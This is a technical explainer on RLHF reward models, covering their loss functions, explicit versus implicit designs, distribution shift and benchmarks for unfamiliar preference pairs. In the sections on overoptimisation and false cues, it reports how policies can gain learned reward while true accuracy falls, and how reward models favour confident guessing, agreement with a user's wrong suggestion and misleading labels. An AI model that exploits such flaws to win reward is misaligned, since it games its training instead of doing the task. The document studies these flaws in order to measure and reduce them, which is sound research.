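# How reward models rank unfamiliar preference pairs: testing, uncertainty estimates, hidden-state regularisation and reasoning judges

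## What a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses by how much people would like them. To build one, developers ask people to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, then train the network to predict their choices. The trained model replaces the human judges, either to select among candidate responses or to supply the reward when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

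Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of internet text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that this is a different objective from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. In that study, labellers preferred a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained against a learned reward, to the original with 175 billion. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can say which of two answers is better, so a reward model learns from their comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

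Developers now often use automatic checks as the reward for tasks where a program can verify the answer, including much of mathematics and coding, and use learned rewards for the rest. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares the two under a single training recipe. With a verifier alone, the quality of open-ended conversation stayed low regardless of the prompts used, and improving it required a reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a current language model trained with the same division between verifiers and reward models.

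### From comparisons to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Labellers can produce many pairs at once by ranking several responses. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so a model of their choices has to be probabilistic.

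The usual way to get them is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a numerical worth r(x, y), the reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the predicted probability that the first response is preferred is 69%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

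Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the labeller chose the first response and 1.17 if the labeller chose the second. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference has size 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so training adjusts the difference most for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. If 69% of labellers choose the first response, the opposing gradients cancel out at a difference of 0.8.

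Adding 5 to both rewards makes them 6.2 and 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt, and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy (the language model under training) in RLHF. A reward of 6.2 therefore means nothing by itself or in comparison with a reward for another prompt. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The constant doesn't affect ranking, but Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that it is a problem for putting an error bar on a single score.

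### The forms a reward model can take

A pointwise reward model computes a score r(x, y) for one response at a time. A pairwise reward model takes in the prompt and both responses together and outputs one number, p(x, y₁, y₂), for how strongly the first is preferred. The loss is the same with p in place of the difference in scores, so it leaves no undetermined constant that depends only on the prompt. A pairwise model can also represent preferences that no set of separate scores fits, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It takes more compute to run, since comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 evaluations instead of eight, and its output may depend on which response comes first. Xu and colleagues counter this order effect by training on every pair in both orders.

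The other choice is how to get the number out of a language model. Internally, such a model turns a text into a hidden state, a vector h of activations, and a final layer converts h into probabilities for the next token. An explicit reward model drops that layer and puts a linear head in its place, a single vector of weights u:

r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a weighted sum of the entries of its hidden state, h. Pairwise models can do the same, but they compute h from the prompt and both responses.

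An implicit reward model adds no head. It reads the same prompt and response, and its reward is how much more probable the trained language model π makes the response than a reference model π_ref does, usually the model from which training began:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

With β at 0.1, a response that training has made twenty times as probable earns 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula from the RLHF objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. The best policy for that objective has a known form:

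π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives the implicit reward plus β ln Z(x). The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts this result into the loss and trains the language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The resulting score depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, which is why implicit reward models respond differently to unfamiliar wording.

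A generative judge writes its verdict as text. It reads the prompt, one or both responses and some grading instructions, and a simple pattern match extracts the verdict; a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. There are ways to get a number from such a model as well. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe a variant that asks whether y is a good response to x and takes the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward:

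r(x, y) = π("Yes" | x, y, question)

The judge used for Step 3.5 Flash reasons about a response alongside a fixed reference answer, then outputs its confidence that the response would win. The literature often calls any model that outputs only a number "discriminative". *RRC* (2026) does this, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) applies the term to both explicit and implicit models.

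### Ranking accuracy and the kinds of shift

The standard measure of all these models is ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half, so guessing scores 50%. A correctly ranked pair counts the same whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or by 3.

Disagreement among labellers limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. If labellers judge independently and agree 72.6% of the time, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match an individual label between 73% of the time, if the disagreement is concentrated in as few pairs as possible, and 84%, if it is spread evenly over all pairs. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on labellers whose choices were in the training data, which is better than it sounds given this limit, and 69.6% on other labellers.

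Those figures are in-distribution, or close to it, because the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. Out-of-distribution pairs come from a different source, and it matters what has changed. An early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), varied prompts and responses separately, for example by changing their language. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) built test sets for prompt shift and response shift from existing data. Razin and colleagues distinguish a change of wording from a change of subject. The table gives one pair for each kind of shift; the wording in the token-level row is illustrative.

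| Shift | Training pairs | Unfamiliar pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt shift | A Reddit post with two summaries | A CNN news article with two summaries, judged by the same labellers |
| Response shift | A prompt from the chat dataset UltraFeedback with two of the dataset's own responses | A prompt from the same dataset with two new responses from a Llama-3 model |
| Token-level shift | A statement, with "Yes, I agree" chosen over "No, I disagree" | The same statement, with "That matches my view" chosen over "I see it differently" |
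| Domain shift | A chat question with a helpful and an unhelpful answer | A maths problem with a correct and an incorrect solution |

The categories overlap, since a paraphrase is a narrow response shift and a new domain usually changes both prompts and responses. A test set's category also depends on the training data. The maths portion of RewardBench, a public test collection, is a domain shift for a model trained on chat, but Razin and colleagues class it as a token-level shift for a model trained on another set of maths problems.

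### Why the responses keep moving

Developers cannot avoid distribution shift by training a reward model on the kind of data it will score, because using the model changes the responses it scores.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. This leaves the language model unchanged, but the selected responses are no longer typical of its output. Their KL divergence from ordinary samples is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

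Policy-gradient training changes the language model itself. At each step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes each response more or less probable in proportion to its advantage, meaning its reward minus a baseline for that prompt. One common baseline is the average reward of the other responses in the same group. With m responses,

Aᵢ = r(x, yᵢ) − average of the others = (1/(m − 1)) · Σ over j ≠ i of [r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ)]

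Rewards of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2 give advantages of 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6. Advantages depend only on differences between rewards, so the constant that depends only on the prompt cancels out and a pairwise model can supply the rewards. The algorithms PPO, GRPO and RLOO differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and limit the size of each update.

After the first update, the policy is no longer the model whose responses the labellers compared. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare the reward-model weights that best fit human preferences on the original model's responses, θ°, with those that best fit them on the current policy's responses, θ*. On the current responses, the loss of θ° is always at least as high as the loss of θ*, and the two are generally equal only at the start. Collecting more labels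 on the original model's responses does not close this gap. The argument assumes that no setting of the weights reproduces human preferences exactly, which is a safe assumption for any real reward model. The training set also cannot cover every possible response in advance, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of a hundred tokens. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, observe that as training continues, the policy moves further from the responses the reward model was trained on.

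Fresh labels help for a while, but each new round of training changes the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons of outputs from the current best policy and training a new reward model on them, although most of their data came from the earlier, supervised models. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes how repeating this process creates a feedback loop, because the policy generates the reward model's training data.

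### Overoptimisation

Push hard enough on a learned reward and true quality stops rising, or falls, while the learned reward keeps climbing. This is overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimised against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection the curve followed

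gold score = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

with α and β fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the one in the RLHF objective). The peak lies at d = α/2β, and selecting harder than that makes the responses worse. Policy-gradient training gave a curve of a similar kind, with log d in place of the second d.

The same thing happens with tasks whose answers can be checked. In one maths experiment in *Cooper* (2025), the training reward of a policy trained against a fixed reward model rose sharply to nearly 1.0, while its accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52%.

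It is unclear how much of this is due to shift. In a two-dimensional toy task, Ackermann and colleagues found that the reward model's ranking accuracy declined as the policy moved away from its starting point, and that the true reward rose at first and then fell. Their language-model evidence is harder to interpret. They reweighted the original pairs to resemble the current policy's output, retrained the reward model, and re-anchored the KL penalty to the latest policy. Together, these changes raised a summariser's win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%. In a single-run comparison, re-anchoring alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild, because they raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.01.

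More preference data postpones the problem, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence allowed or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Squaring the number of comparisons would therefore double the divergence worth allowing and raise the attainable gain by only about 40%.

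## Testing a reward model on unfamiliar pairs and finding what it gets wrong

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from its training source shows whether training worked, but is weak evidence of how the model will rank responses it is given later. A useful test also measures accuracy on sets that each differ from the training data in a known way, such as new prompts, responses from another language model, reworded copies or a new subject. If accuracy is 87% on held-out chat pairs and 70% on code, the tester can attribute the 17-point drop to the change of subject.

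The test pairs must also be new to the model. It is easy to search the training data for exact copies of the test prompts, and comparing embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) also catches paraphrases. A benchmark's own overlap check may not cover the reward model's training data. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made sure that none of their prompts overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. Those evaluations test finished language models, so anyone training a reward model still has to compare the benchmark with their own preference data.

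The results should list accuracy by domain and difficulty, because an average can hide a failure. One leading model of 2024 averaged 70% on a benchmark but scored 96% on safety and 55% on code. It is then worth reading the misranked pairs, starting with those that have the widest reward gaps. Advantages are proportional to differences in reward, so these errors would push a policy hardest in the wrong direction.

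### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 build their pairs

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced a public collection of 2,985 prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that many of the chat pairs come from two existing chatbot evaluations, with labels checked by hand. The harder chat pairs include adversarial examples, and the coding pairs match a correct program with a buggy one. The safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers refusals for harmful requests and answers for harmless ones. By early 2025 the best models scored above 95%, which left little room to tell them apart.

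RewardBench 2 is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. The table compares the domains and gives the scores Malik and colleagues reported for the leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters.

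| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the incorrect responses | Leader's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them planted | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | The answer is wrong | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should refuse, or the reverse | 96.7 |
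| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly altered version of the prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong answers to a question with several right ones | 81.2 |

The Ties domain contains requests with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers' scores should exceed the spread among the right answers' scores. Otherwise a policy could gain more reward by always answering "green" than by avoiding mistakes.

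The leading model's overall score on RewardBench 2 is 84.1%. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that it still led the public leaderboard. The top five models were within about 5 points of each other, and the top ten within about 8. The paper's own run gave the same model 89.4%. Most of the difference could come from the averaging. The official score is an unweighted mean over the six domains, and weighting them by their number of prompts raises 84.1% to 88.7%. RewardBench 2 scores are therefore comparable only if they are averaged the same way.

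### RM-Bench and the pairs in which style favours the wrong answer

Benchmarks often take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then rank the pairs correctly by detecting the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this shortcut in *RM-Bench* by using one language model, GPT-4o, to write nearly all the responses, both better and worse.

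For the chat pairs they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code they sampled many solutions to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Most of the safety pairs combine a refusal with a harmful answer from a different, uncensored model.

They then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "easy" comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the incorrect response is more elaborate. *AdaJudge* (2026) still uses the benchmark with the same split.

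In one example, a correct response to a question about Schrödinger's cat attributed the effect to quantum superposition and received a reward of 4.48. Changing one word, "superposition", to "entanglement" made the response wrong but lowered its reward only to 4.47. A longer version with the same error received 4.66, more than the correct response.

The top model in the 2024 results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. On hard comparisons, it scored only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Random errors alone cannot keep a score reliably below 50%, so something other than correctness is determining the ranking, and the only other systematic difference here is style.

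The three scores also give a rough estimate of how much style affects this model's rankings. Converted to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], they are 2.1, 1.1 and −0.1. Correctness alone contributes 1.1. A style advantage adds 1.0 when the correct answer has it and subtracts 1.2 when the wrong answer does, so style affected the rankings about as much as correctness.

A high score on hard comparisons doesn't prove that a model ignores style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard comparisons but only 57.5% on easy ones, which suggests that it prefers plain responses. The gap between the two scores is a better measure of style bias than either score alone. These figures are for 2024 models, and generative judges have since done far better. Xu and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9% on the hard subset.

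### How much of a difference is sampling error

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited sample of pairs. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent pairs, the standard error is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

For a reward model with 87% accuracy on 2,985 pairs, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 85.8% to 88.2%. With the same accuracy on 220 pairs, the standard error is 2.3 points and the interval runs from 82.6% to 91.4%. A three-point improvement on the smaller set could easily be luck.

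Two models can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same pairs, because pairs that both rank correctly or both misrank don't affect the difference in their scores. If n is the number of pairs and d is the share that exactly one model ranks correctly, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). With d at 8% and n at 2,985, it is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the two scores were treated as independent.

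RewardBench 2 averages its domain scores with equal weight, so its 102 Ties prompts count as much as its 495 Focus prompts. Most of the error in the average therefore comes from the small domains. If each domain score is treated as a simple proportion, the leader's average of 84.1% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The runner-up scored 82.1%, and without prompt-by-prompt results, the two-point lead isn't enough to tell which model is better.

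The nine comparisons for an RM-Bench prompt are not independent either, since they all compare restyled versions of the same two answers. If each of the 1,327 prompts is counted once, the 46.6% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it is only about two standard errors below chance. The maths and code results, 28.4% and 30.7%, are much more clearly below chance, with standard errors of 2 and 3 points.

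All these calculations account only for random variation in which pairs were chosen. If every pair in a test shares a flaw, adding more pairs like them narrows the interval but doesn't remove the flaw.

### Choosing the pairs on which reward models disagree

Most pairs in a fixed benchmark are ones that every good model ranks correctly, so they don't help distinguish those models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a large pool of unlabelled responses and collects labels only where two reward models disagree most.

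Reward models use different scales, so the method first rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the pool. Writing s for the rescaled score, the discrepancy between models A and B on a pair of responses is

D = |[s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)] − [s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂)]|

If A scores the two responses 0.8 and 0.3 while B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, D is |0.5 − (−0.3)| = 0.8. For every two models, the method keeps the ten pairs with the largest D and asks a judge which response is better. When the verdict agrees with only one of the models, that model gets a win. A Bradley-Terry fit to the wins then ranks the models, just as it would rank responses.

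Luo and colleagues compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts, each with five responses drawn from 20 language models. They rewrote the prompts, which came from public benchmarks, to reduce the chance that the reward models had seen them. Ten models form 45 match-ups, so the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to label only 450 of the 10,000 pairs in the pool. On a sample of 200 pairs, the judge agreed with the majority vote of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

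The resulting ranking differs sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the ten on RewardBench 2, came last and agreed with the judge on 24.9% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an older, larger model that ranks fourth of the ten on RewardBench 2, came first with 91.6%.

These rates, including the 24.9%, measure how each model does against these particular rivals on their most contested pairs, which may be rare in practice, so they should not be read as overall accuracy. When two models rank a pair in opposite ways, one must be right and the other wrong, so agreement rates on such pairs average 50% however good the models are, and the ten rates here average 49.9%. Each model appears in only 90 pairs, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The models in fourth, fifth and sixth place, at 49.9%, 48.3% and 44.1%, are therefore not clearly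 different, although the top and bottom of the table are far apart.

Luo and colleagues interpret the reordering as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate some models, but there are other possible explanations. The rescaling depends on each model's highest and lowest scores, so a single extreme response can change which pairs the method selects. Some disagreements may also reflect taste. In one example, about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, both answers correctly debunk the myth of mass suicide, but a Skywork model preferred the shorter one and the judge preferred the more comprehensive one. The judge agreed closely with the researchers, which suggests that people also prefer more comprehensive answers, but preferring the shorter of two correct answers is a milder fault than preferring a wrong one.

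### Changing what the user asks for

The benchmarks above treat one response as better for everyone. Users often want different things from the same information, and a reward model's scores should reflect this when the prompt makes it clear. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 instances in chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

For each instance, language models wrote four responses to one question in clearly different styles, varying formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, they then wrote a prompt that it suits best. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request from someone drafting legal documents, and a long, casual explanation goes with a request from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, making 12 prompts per instance.

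The same four responses appear under every prompt, and each is the right choice under one prompt and a wrong choice under the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt and ranked responses by any fixed style preference, such as for more detail, would therefore score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on picking the best of four.

Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations: eight explicit reward models, two implicit ones, and 14 ways of prompting or scoring with generative models. The explicit model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy, 70.0%, and picked the best of four responses 49.2% of the time. The best generative configuration, in which Qwen3-235B ranked all four responses at once, scored 69.8% and 49.3% on the same measures. Some configurations that graded each response with a whole number from 1 to 10 scored well below 50% on pairs, one of them as low as 30%, at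 least partly because ties count as errors.

The two leaders differ in how consistently they rank responses to paraphrased prompts. Zhou and Li count a result as consistent when all three wordings of a prompt produce the same ranking of the four responses. The explicit model was consistent 58% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 16%. However, consistency is only useful if the rankings are also accurate. The two implicit models were consistent in 56% and 59% of cases, but their pairwise accuracy was 54% and 55%, barely better than chance. A model whose rankings depend little on the prompt would produce roughly these results.

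Language models wrote all the requests and responses in English, so the results may not carry over to how real users state their preferences. Zhou and Li also filtered out incorrect maths and code, so a low reasoning score (the best explicit model reached 65.9%) reflects trouble matching an explanation to its audience, not trouble spotting errors.

### False cues: length, confidence, position and agreement

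When a reward model scores a wrong response above a correct one, the wrong response may also be longer, more confident and better formatted, so the ranking alone doesn't show which feature mattered. A tester can find out by changing one feature, keeping the rest fixed and scoring the pair again. Fein and colleagues did this systematically with five reward models. Four are recent, including the RewardBench 2 leader, and the fifth is a 2023 model built on the smaller DeBERTa network.

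The length test used school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a correct one padded to 477. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Short correct answer (%) | Padded correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
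| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

The old reward model favoured long answers and could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The new models have the opposite bias and often score a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. A test that only checks whether longer responses win would not detect the bias towards short ones.

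They also tried removing the cue from inside the model. They took the average hidden state for padded correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct answers, and scaled the result to a unit vector v. For each new response they then deleted the part of the hidden state h that lies along v:

h′ = h − ⟨v, h⟩v

When the reward is ⟨u, h⟩, as in an explicit model with a linear head, removing the length direction v from h subtracts exactly that direction's contribution to the reward, ⟨v, h⟩⟨u, v⟩. Accuracy on padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the AllenAI model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for the larger Qwen-based one. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so its apparent skill on long answers had come from their length. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

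Expressed confidence has a stronger effect on reward models' scores. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". Adding the hedge to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. On multiple-choice maths problems, the RewardBench 2 leader scored a hedged correct answer above a flatly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. A policy trained against such a reward model would earn more reward by guessing confidently than by expressing doubt.

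The position of the correct option in a list within the prompt affects even pointwise models, which score each response separately. When the options appeared in a sentence, moving the correct one from first to last place changed the leading model's accuracy by 24.3 points on school maths, but by only 1.8 points on a test of general knowledge and not at all on BigBench, a collection of varied tasks. A bias measured in one domain may therefore not hold in another.

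The five models also tended to favour agreement with the user. When Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Deleting a single direction did not fix this, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Rewards also correlated, more weakly, with how typical a response was of particular language models. The correlation was usually around 0.1 but was 0.2 to 0.4 for some of them, so a reward model may favour or penalise a familiar writing style whatever the content.

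### Sensitivity to rewording

A reward model's ranking of two responses should stay the same when edits don't change their meaning. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to RewardBench pairs and tested ten of RewardBench's top models, seven that output a score and three generative ones. Some transformations imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech transcription errors. Others are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one.

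Accuracy fell for all kinds of model and often dropped below chance on the misleading versions. RewardBench itself has a flaw in its maths pairs, where every chosen response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every rejected response puts it under an "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, one model's accuracy dropped from over 95% to 73%. The ranking of the models also changed, with the most accurate of the seven scoring models on the original pairs losing its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

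Training can reduce this sensitivity. Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training response y as ỹ and penalised any difference between the two scores. With s as the human rating, the loss for each response was

[r(x, y) − s]² + α[r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ)]²

On ordinary chat pairs, the average accuracy lost to the transformations shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9. Most of the transformations were unlike paraphrasing, so the benefit extended to changes that were absent from the model's training. Accuracy on the transformed pairs rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, but accuracy on the original pairs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, so selecting by the standard benchmark alone would have favoured the more brittle model.

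The exception was safety, where the penalty lowered accuracy on transformed pairs from 75.3% to 73.1%. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because their training data contained no examples aimed at safety.

### Thin coverage

Some pairs go wrong with no misleading cue in sight, because the training data offered too little to learn from.

In controlled runs, Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public preference collections, Skywork and Tulu, separately and together. The effect of coverage varied by domain, with the Skywork data helping most with focus and safety and the Tulu data with factuality. For every base model they tried, training on both collections gave a higher average score than training on either alone.

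In maths, however, the base language model mattered more than the choice of preference dataset. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 outperformed those built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is consistent with the Qwen models' own strength in maths. If a reward model misranks maths solutions, switching to a base model that is better at maths may therefore help more than adding more chat preferences.

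## Choosing between an explicit and an implicit reward model

Developers who have a base language model and preference pairs still have to decide how to compute a reward from the model. Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and minimise the same loss on the same pairs, but they often rank unfamiliar pairs differently.

A language model trained with DPO already provides an implicit reward model, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) lists avoiding an extra training phase as one advantage of this approach. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too. Each token therefore gets its own score without further annotation, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) points out.

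Developers who only want a reward model don't save compute by using an implicit one. Lin and colleagues needed about 12 GPU-hours to train an explicit model with 2 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, and roughly twice that for DPO, because DPO worked best with two passes over the data. Scoring with an implicit reward also takes more compute, since it requires running both the trained model and the reference model.

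### How large the gap is

Lin and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of explicit and implicit reward models on unfamiliar data. They used three base models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and five train-test settings. In three of the settings, they trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others, which changed both the prompts and the responses. The datasets included chatbot conversations, answers to questions from the web and summaries. The table averages their results over the three base models.

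| Training data | Explicit, familiar pairs (%) | Implicit, familiar pairs (%) | Explicit, unfamiliar pairs (%) | Implicit, unfamiliar pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 65.4 |

The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on familiar pairs and over 90% on unfamiliar pairs. Across all five settings, the implicit models were 3 points less accurate out of distribution on average, and 7 points less accurate at worst.

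Choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on unfamiliar datasets. After training on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with human preference labels, the implicit version of Gemma-7B scored 75.3% on held-out pairs from that dataset and the explicit version scored 71.7%. On the other five datasets, the implicit version scored 66.3% and the explicit version 68.3%.

In the detailed results for Gemma-2B, the explicit model was ahead in 11 of 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, so the 90% win rate doesn't mean that explicit models win on nearly every dataset. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit model was about a point better on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, which are also chat collections. The explicit model's largest leads came when the test data differed more from the training data, such as 5 points when Gemma-2B was trained on HH-RLHF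 and tested on Nectar.

The remaining two settings used only Gemma-2B. One tested prompt shift with the news summaries described earlier, and the other tested response shift with the Llama-3 responses. The explicit model was more accurate in both.

A few points of ranking accuracy can matter a good deal when the rewards are used to train a policy. Lin and colleagues trained a Gemma-2B model with DPO, then improved it with two more rounds of DPO. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to every prompt, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new preference pair. The reward model faced both kinds of shift, because the prompts were new to it and the policy kept changing.

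The policy started with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.09% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Explicit rewards raised it to 13.56% and then 13.86%, while implicit rewards raised it to 11.02% and then 11.13%. The total gain was 3.8 points with explicit rewards and 1.0 with implicit rewards, although the published figures have no error bars.

### Judging well without learning to write well

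One popular explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model must learn to write responses as well as judge them. Its reward for a response rises only when the underlying language model becomes relatively more likely to write that response. Writing a correct proof or program is usually harder than checking one, so a model that has to learn both might judge less well than one that only learns to check.

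Razin and colleagues showed that the argument fails, because an implicit model can judge perfectly while remaining hopeless at writing. Their proof starts from the reference model, multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(δ/β) / Z(x) if y is correct, and π_ref(y | x) / Z(x) if it is not

Putting this into the formula for the implicit reward gives δ − β ln Z(x) for every correct response and −β ln Z(x) for every incorrect one. The model therefore ranks every correct response above every incorrect one by the same margin, δ, but its total probability of writing a correct response is at most e^(δ/β) times the reference model's. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, that factor is about 20. If the reference model solved a problem once in a billion attempts, the new model would solve it at most about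 once in 50 million.

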